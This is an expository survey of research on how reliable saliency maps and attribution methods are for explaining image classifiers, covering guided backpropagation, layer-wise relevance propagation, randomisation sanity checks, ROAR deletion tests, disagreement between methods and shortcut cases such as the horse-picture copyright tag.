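Selvaraju and colleagues noticed that guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for the cat and the dog in a photograph. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained why in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They first analysed a small, untrained convolutional network with one layer of filters, a ReLU and a prediction layer, with every weight drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. Its plain gradient map looks like noise. But if the network has enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input picture, whichever class one asks about.

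At each small patch of the picture, the backward pass adds up the filters, each multiplied by the signal that reaches it from the class score. The ReLU lets through only filters that point roughly in the patch's direction. In the plain gradient, the signals are positive or negative at random, so these filters mostly cancel. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals, so the remaining filters reinforce each other. Their differences average out, leaving the direction they share, which is that of the patch.

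A patch of two pixels with values (2, 0) shows how guided backpropagation can reproduce the input. Suppose the network has 100 copies each of the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two kinds match the patch. If each filter receives a signal of +1 or −1 at random, the signals mostly cancel in the gradient, leaving a small random remainder. Guided backpropagation keeps only the matching filters that receive +1, about 50 copies of each kind. Their sum is 50 × (1, 1) + 50 × (1, −1) = (100, 0), which is the original patch multiplied by 50.

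The averaging works because convolutional filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, are needed to restore a patch with an error below 0.1. When they replaced the convolutional layer with one in which every unit is connected to the whole picture, 70,000 units gave a worse image than 64 filters had. Deconvolution produces only noise in the simplest version of the network but behaves much like guided backpropagation once the network includes pooling.

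The theorem assumes random weights, so it does not directly cover trained networks. For these, Nie and colleagues give a looser argument based on VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network. Its trained filters respond to edges and other patterns, so the map leaves out patches without such patterns and restores only part of the picture. That part hardly depends on the class, because the weights leading into different units of the first layer after the convolutions are distributed almost identically.

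Their experiments support this. They changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the guided backpropagation and deconvolution maps stayed almost the same. They also compared maps for pairs of randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, and again only the gradient maps differed much.

### Rules that lose the later layers

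Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a related fault in layer-wise relevance propagation. They first examined the version with α = 1 and β = 0, which divides relevance only among positive contributions. Because this version never passes on a negative number, each layer mixes the relevance of different units a little more, and nothing in the backward pass can separate them.

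Suppose every layer has two units. The first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and an explanation of "dog" with all of it on the second.

| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
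|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
| 1 | 70% / 30% | 40% / 60% |
| 2 | 61% / 39% | 52% / 48% |
| 3 | 58.3% / 41.7% | 55.6% / 44.4% |

Each layer shrinks the gap between the two to 30% of its previous size, so after ten layers it would be less than 0.001% of its original size.

Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix of non-negative numbers. Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting point into the same pattern, varying only in size. The proof excludes some special cases, such as matrices with columns at right angles to each other. In the limit, the last layer, where the network separates "cat" from "dog", can only make the whole map brighter or dimmer, and rescaling the map removes even that difference.

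Real networks have a limited number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far the process goes in practice. They put two random sets of relevance values into a late layer, passed both back towards the picture and measured the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly every modified rule, including guided backpropagation, deconvolution and the popular αβ setting with α = 2 and β = 1. (Sixt and colleagues subtract the β term, whereas Bach and colleagues add it and would write β = −1.) This αβ setting passes on negative relevance, so the proof does not apply to it and the evidence for it is purely experimental. The affected methods also gave almost identical maps for the correct class and a random one.

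The basic LRP rule avoids this failure because it amounts to gradient times input, and gradients contain negative numbers. DeepLIFT also avoids it, because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT failed in the same way as the other methods. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME and SHAP are unaffected because they do not use modified rules of this kind.

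Using the basic LRP rule for the final layers and other LRP rules for the rest helps somewhat. In VGG-16, changing the class could then change which areas of the map were brighter, but not which details appeared within them. In ResNet-50, the problem remained.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that this basic fault went largely unnoticed partly because people blame the network when a map looks unreasonable. They add that pictures in the standard collections usually show a single object, so people don't see that the map would look the same for another class. They also allow that the fault may do little harm in some uses. For example, a map of a brain scan with signs of Alzheimer's disease may need only the local detail that earlier layers pick up, and the scan contains no second disease that could be confused with it.

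In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) prove that guided backpropagation, LRP with positive contributions only and two similar methods all approximately return the picture in a random network with one hidden layer. Their proof needs weaker assumptions than that of Nie and colleagues. They also interpret the maps more favourably, as showing the information from the picture that passes through the active units and that the network then uses for its decision, rather than as importance scores for the pixels.

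Trained filters discard part of the picture, and a guided backpropagation map shows what is left. Someone could use it to check whether fine detail survives. But a doctor usually wants to know why the model chose "pneumonia" over "healthy", and what passes the filters is much the same for both answers. Calling the map "information used in the decision" therefore overstates what it shows.

### Same predictions, different maps

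Two models can give the same probabilities for every picture and still have different gradient maps. Suppose a classifier takes two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and computes a "cat" score of 3x₁ and a "dog" score of x₁. The gradient of the "cat" score is (3, 0), so the map highlights only the first pixel. Adding 100x₂ to both scores changes this gradient to (3, 100), and the map now highlights mainly the second pixel. But the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, which is still 2x₁, so the second pixel has no effect on any prediction.

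Srinivas and Fleuret showed in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2021) that the same trick works with any function of the picture in place of 100x₂. The trick can therefore give a classifier almost any gradient map without changing its predictions. The usual training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for every version, although other features of training may favour some versions in practice.

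Whether the altered model "uses" the second pixel depends on what counts as its output. Changing that pixel changes both scores, so a map of either score should show it. For most purposes, though, people care about the prediction, so they should map the probability or the difference between the two scores, where the added function cancels. Medical classifiers with a single score for "disease" do not have this problem, because there is no second score to add the same function to, and the probability determines the score.

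A harmless change in how pictures are stored can also alter a map. Suppose one model takes black pixels as 0 and white pixels as 1, and its score is 2x, where x is a pixel's stored value. A second model takes the same pictures with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black is −1 and white is 0. Its first layer adds a constant to compensate, so its score is 2x + 2. The two models give the same score for every picture, and both have a gradient of 2. But for a white pixel, gradient times input is 2 × 1 = 2 in the first model and 2 × 0 = 0 in the second.

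Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues described this problem in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017). Integrated gradients have it if the user sets the baseline to 0 in both models, since 0 is black in one and white in the other. If the baseline is a black picture in both, the attributions agree. The baseline is worth checking because many programs subtract an average colour from each picture before passing it to the network, so a baseline of zeros is a flat mid-tone image.

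People have also deliberately altered maps without changing the model's predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites this as evidence that several incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well.

Two separately trained models can be equally accurate but have contradictory maps for the same picture, which Madsen and colleagues count among the problems of post-hoc explanation. The models may have learned to use different features, in which case their maps should differ. It would be a mistake to conclude from one model's map that the task has to be done that way.

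### Features that help without being informative

The examples so far concern whether a map matches the model. People often use maps to learn about the data too, for instance to find which part of a scan shows signs of disease. A map that matches the model perfectly can still mislead them about the data.

A simple example is an X-ray classifier with two inputs. The first is the brightness of the lung, x₁ = z + d, where z is a disease signal and d is an exposure level that varies from scan to scan. The second is the brightness of an empty corner, x₂ = d. The best way to recover z is to subtract x₂ from x₁, which means weights of 1 and −1. A gradient map without signs therefore highlights both inputs equally, even though the corner by itself contains no information about the disease, because exposure is the same on average for sick and healthy patients.

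Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may use the patient's age to correct the blood pressure reading. In photographs, the lighting or an object that partly covers the one to classify could play this role. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) later tested such effects by planting watermarks in pictures of cats and dogs. Their paper, *Feature salience*, notes that a model may need to use an uninformative watermark to remove it from the animal underneath.

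The suppressor can even get the larger weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two features contain noise, but only the first also contains the signal. If the noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best weight for the second feature is −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight for the first. With s₁ = 2, s₂ = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the second weight is 3.2 times as large as the first in absolute value. A gradient map would then be brightest on the feature that carries no information about the class.

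To rule this out, Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature has a statistical association with the target. They list gradients, LRP, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP among the methods that violate this condition, though for Shapley values, whether they violate it may depend on how one defines the payout. They conclude that such maps cannot reliably serve many of their intended purposes, such as checking a model against expert knowledge or discovering new signs of disease.

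One can reply that the model does use the corner. In a scan with z = 1 and d = 2, the lung is 3, the corner is 2 and the score is 1. Brightening only the corner to 5 lowers the score to −2. A map that left the corner blank would not show this dependence, and a hospital that crops its scans differently would get wrong predictions without warning. On this view the map is faithful, and the error is to read it as a fact about the disease. Also, although x₂ alone is uninformative, x₁ and x₂ together determine z exactly.

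Haufe and colleagues question whether it makes sense to speak of "using a feature" in such a case. If a technician repeats the scan with an exposure of 5, the lung becomes 6, the corner becomes 5 and the score is still 1. Across real patients, the score does not vary with the corner. The model cancels out the effect of exposure, so it is wrong to say that it bases its decision on exposure.

Both calculations are correct, but they hold different things fixed. Editing only the corner tests how the model's output responds to the corner while the lung stays the same. Repeating the scan changes both, as usually happens in practice. The first test is the right one for finding out how the model could break, but the second may matter more for fairness. Suppose a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex. Haufe and colleagues point out that the model may be exploiting that information, or it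 may be using it to remove the effect of sex from other features so that its output does not depend on sex. A map highlights sex in both cases. The researchers also acknowledge that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and highlighting a suppressor is correct for that purpose.

A method called Pattern gives suppressors no credit. For a linear model, it measures how the output varies with each feature separately. In the X-ray example, the output z varies with the lung but not with the corner, so the lung gets all the credit. However, Pattern can also highlight features that the model ignores. If sick patients often had a chest drain and the model gave the drain a weight of zero, the drain would still vary with the output and receive credit. A single map cannot mark exactly the features the model uses and also exactly those that are informative about the label, because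 these are different sets.

Testing the map by deleting pixels does not settle the dispute. Without the corner, the classifier can no longer correct for exposure and its accuracy drops, so the corner would also appear important in a deletion test.

### From the model to the phenomenon

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that an accurate model and a faithful explanation cannot on their own reveal how the world works, however good both are, though scientists sometimes hope they will. Researchers test a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison checks whether the model reaches its predictions in the same way that the phenomenon produces the outcomes.

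The X-ray classifier with weights of 1 and −1 is an extreme case. It recovers the disease signal without error, and its gradient describes exactly what it computes, yet the empty corner of the film plays no part in the disease. This is obvious to anyone who knows what the corner is. If the map highlighted an unfamiliar pattern in a brain scan, only other evidence could show that the pattern played no part in the disease.

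Oh and Jin agree that nobody needs the mechanism when the goal is prediction and the predictions are right. Their argument concerns claims about causes and mechanisms. Even there, a map may suggest a hypothesis, provided that established theory, results from better understood systems or a possible experiment give some reason to take it seriously. For the race models, even a perfectly faithful map would show only what the network relies on. Explaining why that feature differs between groups of patients would take separate evidence about the patients, the scanners or the way hospitals take and process the images.

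## Tests that randomise the network or delete the highlighted pixels

The proofs show that a map can mislead, but not how often this happens with networks that people train and use. Nobody has a correct map for such a network to compare with, so researchers rely on indirect tests. They either randomise the network's weights and check whether the map changes, or delete the highlighted pixels and check whether the predictions get worse.

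### Randomising the network

If a map stays the same after a network has lost everything it learned, the map can't be showing what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues used this idea in 2018 to test maps of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the class scores and working back towards the pixels. After each step, they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. They also randomised single layers on their own, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or clothing.

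Adebayo and colleagues used several scores to measure how alike two maps are. Spearman rank correlation compares the order of the pixels in each map, from lowest to highest value. It is 1 if the orders match and near 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers calculated it both with and without the signs of the pixel values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, and another score compares their edges.

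The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed strongly. Guided backpropagation maps barely changed even when every weight was random, which fits the proof that the method roughly redraws the input image. Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed either, even though they are built partly from the Grad-CAM maps. A reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' submitted paper suspected an error because the guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation ones.

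In the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. Similarity scores that ignore the signs of the attributions also stayed high, but the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Suppose four pixels have attributions of 4, −3, 0 and 0, and randomising the network changes these to −5, 2, 0 and 0. The order of the pixels stays the same if signs are ignored, but it is reversed if they are included, and the pixel that counted most for the class now counts most against it.

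The bird remains visible because both methods multiply by the pixel values, which don't depend on the network. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) left this factor out of integrated gradients and repeated the test. The maps then looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was about half as high as with the factor included. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to look at the maps with and without the factor, although integrated gradients lose completeness without it.

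In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label "7". They trained networks to over 95% accuracy on these pictures, which is possible only by memorising them. On new pictures, the networks did no better than guessing. Their gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed a lot from those of networks trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of the digit, and the digit was still visible in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input.

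Failing this test is weaker evidence against a saliency method than failing the test with random weights. Another reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper pointed out that the features that help a network memorise a picture may be the same ones that help classify it, in which case the map should stay the same.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a fixed formula that marks sharp changes in brightness. Although the detector uses no network or training, its output looked strikingly like guided backpropagation maps. A highlighted outline of a bird therefore doesn't show that the network recognised the bird by its shape, because the edge detector produces the same outline.

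Even an untrained filter can produce edges in a gradient map. Suppose a network slides the random filter (−2, 1, 2) along a row of pixels, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The row is 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, with more 5s to the left and more 1s to the right. The filter's output is positive everywhere except at the last 5 and the first 1, where it is −3 and −7, so the ReLU blocks the signal at those two positions. The gradient for the six pixels is 1, 3, 2, −2, −1, 1, and it is 1 everywhere further out, so the map is flat except around the edge. One reviewer replied that such a simple network really is an edge detector, so a map that shows edges is not wrong.

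Passing the randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the network's weights. As one reviewer put it, the test "can't identify really good explanations, only bad ones". For example, a program could use the weights to seed a random noise generator and present the noise as a saliency map. The noise would change completely whenever the weights changed, so the program would pass, but its maps would show nothing about what the network uses.

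### Whether a good method can fail

Later critics questioned whether the randomisation test identifies bad methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail because of the pictures used in the test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else for a network to respond to, so a correct map highlights the digit whether the network is trained or random. The two maps can therefore look alike even if the method works perfectly.

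They designed tasks in which the correct map differs from a random network's map. In one task, each picture consisted of two small photographs, one from a group of classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The label depended only on the first group. They trained a network to 77% accuracy and compared its maps with those of a random network. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed this test, because the random network's maps lit up on both photographs, while the trained network's maps lit up only on the one that determined the label, an espresso.

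This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training, although the evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores. It does not show that the method explains why the network chooses a class. Baboons and payphones were irrelevant to the label, so the network could learn to discard them in its early layers, and guided backpropagation shows what survives those layers. A harder test would put an espresso and a banana in the same picture and compare the maps for the two classes. Guided backpropagation had already failed such a test with the cat and the dog.

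Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two more technical problems. (Several of them helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which scores poorly on the test, so they have a stake in the matter.) The first problem is that SSIM rewards noise. For each patch, SSIM is a product of two factors, one of which is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

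where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within the patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is this factor. The test counts that as an excellent result, because a low similarity is supposed to mean that the map responded to the change in the network. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the plain gradient may owe part of its good score to that.

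The second problem is that randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers with their trained weights. If those layers have learned to discard the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot recover it, so a faithful map leaves the lake dark before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and computed the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. Facial features, a hat and the outline of a fish stood out both before and after randomisation, while the lake and the grass stayed dark.

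Randomising one layer hardly changes the output of some networks. In a ResNet, skip connections carry each block's input past the block and add it to the block's output, so much of the signal bypasses the random weights. Binder and colleagues randomised individual layers of ResNet-34 and found that its 1,000 class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones. A saliency map that changed completely would therefore overstate how much the network had changed.

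They also compared the methods by occlusion, replacing the highlighted regions of each picture with a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which is nearly the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation test. But a method could do well at occlusion merely by outlining objects, so this result doesn't show that guided backpropagation reveals what the network uses. Most ImageNet photographs show a single object, and blurring that object lowers the score for its class however the method found it.

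Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their first version averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of each picture before comparing them, and randomises the network starting from the input layer. The gradient and SmoothGrad scored worse than before, as expected if noise had raised their earlier scores, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18, so noise accounts for only a small part of the differences.

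Their second version compares the entropy of maps instead of their individual pixels. It sorts the values in a map into bins, and the entropy is high if the values are spread evenly over many bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy when the whole network is randomised, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 gives 0.25. Hedström and colleagues tried ten methods on four combinations of network and data, and no method was consistently the best. This score has its own weakness, because entropy doesn't depend on where the values are. If randomising the network moved the highlight from a bird's head to its tail but left the values the same, the score would be zero, even though the map had clearly changed.

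### Deleting the highlighted pixels

In a deletion test, often called pixel flipping, researchers rank a picture's pixels by their attributions, replace the highest-ranked ones with a neutral colour and run the network again. A map is rated better the more the network's score falls. This tests what a model uses more directly than randomisation does, because it changes the picture and measures the effect on the output. Researchers have applied the same idea to models that predict race from X-rays, covering parts of the images.

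As with occlusion, though, the network may fail only because the damaged picture is unlike its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the pictures, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on pictures like these.

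Their solution, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds this second step into the test:

1. Compute a map for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test pictures.

A low accuracy means that the map found pixels whose information the new network could not get elsewhere. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of attribution methods on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs, with five training runs for each setting. These are some of the ImageNet results with 90% of the pixels deleted:

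| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% |

The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both start from the gradients of noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, but SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad did very badly. On the food photographs, deleting the 90% of pixels it ranked highest lowered accuracy only from 84.54% to 83.14%.

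The three basic methods did worse than random partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed values. Pixels with large negative values therefore came last and stayed in the picture, even though they may strongly affect the network's output. When the team squared the values first, which removes the sign, all three methods did slightly better than random.

### What a deletion score rewards

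ROAR tests a new network, not the one that the map explains. For example, a classifier might rely on a hospital's text tag, and a map might correctly highlight that tag. When ROAR deletes the tag from every scan, the new network may learn to recognise the hospital from the look of its scans instead. Its accuracy then stays high, and the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone, so they measure accuracy at several levels of deletion.

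Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining on data they created with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They deleted the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy dropped quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't drop until those 12 features, 75% of the total, were gone and the informative ones started to be deleted. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR, because deleting uninformative features shouldn't reduce accuracy.

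But all 16 features in this data share a common noise signal. A linear model that fits the data well generally gives weight to the 12 uninformative features too, because it can use them to subtract the noise, just as the X-ray classifier used the empty corner to correct for exposure. The original model did use those 12 features, and the test without retraining correctly detected this. ROAR shows where the information about the label is, not what a given model uses.

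*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as cues. If a map traces a bird exactly, deleting the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. The new network can learn to recognise this hole, in which case the map gets a poor score because it was precise.

Blurry maps, however, get good scores. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated for a workshop in 2026), Song, Cha and Seo first compared two ways of deleting pixels at random from photographs of birds. The retrained network reached 71% accuracy when they deleted half the pixels in a random scatter, but only 28% when they deleted a single random rectangle of the same area. The network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing part such as the head. Neither deletion used any information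 about a network, so the rectangle's much better score (lower accuracy) doesn't measure how well it explains one.

They then blurred the maps of real attribution methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, which covered three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of deletion. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a variant designed to avoid some of ROAR's faults. Many of the gains were small, and the results for Grad-CAM were mixed, perhaps because its maps are already blurry.

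Song and colleagues also prove that a score can improve while a map loses all its information about the model. For example, suppose a picture has two pixels and its label is the value of the first. The map highlights the first pixel for one network and the second pixel for another. If a processing step changes the map so that it always highlights the first pixel, deletion always removes the pixel that determines the label, and the score improves. But the map is now the same for both networks, so it would fail the randomisation test.

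Earlier results showed signs of this bias. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM was among the best methods. The paper's own method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM but caught up once its maps were smoother. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may also have benefited from the bias, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that they tended to delete whole objects.

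### Methods that disagree with each other

No ranking of the methods holds across these tests. Guided backpropagation fails Adebayo and colleagues' test, passes Yona and Greenfeld's, beats the plain gradient in Binder and colleagues' occlusion test and does worse than random deletion in ROAR. Grad-CAM has the best record of the older methods, since its maps change when the network is randomised and it did well on CIFAR-10. However, Song and colleagues' results make it hard to tell how much of the CIFAR-10 result is due to Grad-CAM's coarse grid.

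Users therefore have little basis for choosing between two methods that give different answers, which happens often. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. 22 of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen two methods disagree about whether a past bankruptcy counted towards or against a loan denial.

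Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement, including for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over the superpixels. But Kernel SHAP is a version of LIME with different weights, and both hide the same superpixels, so they could agree because they share a flaw. At the level of single pixels, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, which means the two methods ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders.

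Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because SmoothGrad estimates how sensitive the model's output is to each pixel, while integrated gradients estimate how much each pixel contributes to that output. Both maps can be correct, but a user who reads each one as showing "what the model uses" will think they contradict each other.

Practitioners have no good way to resolve such conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people who work with these tools pairs of explanations for a model that predicts reoffending. In 86% of their answers, they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. They chose Kernel SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it, although nothing in the task showed that it was more accurate.

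*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, with developers controlling how strongly to enforce agreement. This could spare users some confusion, but agreement is not evidence that the explanations are faithful. The proposal also changes the model, so it can't help someone who needs to understand an existing model.

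### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares convincing saliency maps of random networks to a false alarm in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it checked a great many places without correcting for the fact that some would appear to respond by chance.

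The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against random networks. A researcher first chooses a number that expresses the finding. She computes it for the trained network and again for B networks that have the same architecture but random weights. If n of the random networks do at least as well as the trained one, then

p = (1 + n) / (B + 1)

Suppose a pneumonia classifier's maps put 60% of their brightness on the lungs, and a researcher takes this as a sign that the classifier learned to look there. She computes the same percentage for 20 networks with random weights. If none of them reaches 60%, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If five of them do, it is 6/21, or about 0.29. In the second case, the 60% is not evidence of learning, because maps can highlight the lungs that much without any training, perhaps due to the many edges in the lungs.

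Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a method's maps change when the weights become random. The newer proposal tests a specific finding about a specific network and gives a measure of uncertainty. It also takes little compute, because the random networks need no training. The researcher can randomise only some of the layers to see whether the effect depends on them.

The result depends heavily on which number the test compares. For attribution methods, the paper suggests using the correlation between the attributions and the actual effects of changing the input. But the plain gradient describes the effect of tiny changes just as accurately for a random network as for a trained one. The correlation would be high for both, so p would be large and an accurate method would fail the test. For saliency maps, it seems safer to choose a number tied to the conclusion someone wants to draw, such as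 the share of the map's brightness that falls on the lungs.

The paper's experiments concern language models, so they don't show how saliency maps would fare, but they do show how much comparison with a random network can matter. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property such as the sentiment of a film review from a network's internal values. On the language model BERT, probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those of probes on 100 random versions of BERT. The words of the review already carried the information, which survived passing through random layers.

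*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this test a low bar. It recommends that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure errors. They should also report how much the result varies with the data and settings. It exempts exploratory work, where a map is used only to suggest a hypothesis.

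These steps still don't help if several explanations fit equally well. In the paper's example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. The two are equally simple, so simplicity can't be used to choose between them. Setting each unit to 1 in turn while the input is 0 shows that both matter, because the output changes each time. For a classifier that looks for chest drains in two places, the equivalent test would be to add a drain to a scan without one, first in one place and then in the other.

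## Shortcuts found in real models and the part maps played

A method that does badly on randomisation or deletion tests may still be useful if its maps lead people to real faults. In several well-known cases, researchers drew maps for a working classifier and found that it relied on a shortcut. They nearly always ran a second test as well, and that test often provided most of the evidence.

### A tag in the corner of the horse pictures

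*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers for the 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare classifiers. One was a convolutional network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of program that summarises small patches of a picture with fixed formulas and feeds the result to a linear model. Their average precisions on horses were 81.6% and 80.5% (100% would mean that every horse picture ranked above every picture without a horse), so the test scores gave no sign that they worked differently.

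Maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation suggested that the Fisher vector classifier used a shortcut. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector maps were brightest in the lower left corner, on a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag because they came from the same horse-themed website. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) reported the finding in *Analyzing Classifiers*, and apparently nobody had noticed the tags before.

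The team then edited the pictures. With the tag erased, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction stayed the same. With the tag pasted onto a photograph of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier called the car a horse. These edits show that the classifier used the tag, and they would show it even if the map had been wrong. The map's contribution was to tell people where to look. (Whether such maps highlight a tag because the model uses it or because it stands out is a separate question, which Clark and colleagues took up with planted watermarks.)

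The classifier that relied on the tag was not a neural network, so the case provides little evidence about maps of neural networks. Fisher vector classifiers of this type compute separate features for eight areas of the picture, such as its bottom third, so they can easily learn a cue that always appears in the same place. However, *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) later trained a deep model to flag horse pictures as unusual, and the model's heat maps also highlighted the tags, as well as bars and fences.

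The same Fisher vector classifier recognised boats by the water. Its maps highlighted the lower part of the picture and marked the boats themselves as evidence against "boat" where they hid the water. It labelled a photograph of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Photographs like this can test whether the classifier relies on water, as the maps suggested, but this is only one example.

### Sorting the maps instead of reading them

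Few people have the patience to inspect thousands of maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work with spectral relevance analysis:

1. Compute a map for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size, such as 20 × 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the few others that resemble it most.
4. Work out how many groups the links form, and look at some pictures from each group.

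Step 4 uses the matrix L = D − W, where W records the links between maps and D counts each map's links. The eigenvalues of L, a set of numbers computed from the matrix, include one that is exactly zero for every group with no links to the others. If four maps form two separate pairs, for example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. A weak link of strength 0.1 between the pairs changes them to about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. The two small values followed by a jump still indicate two groups.

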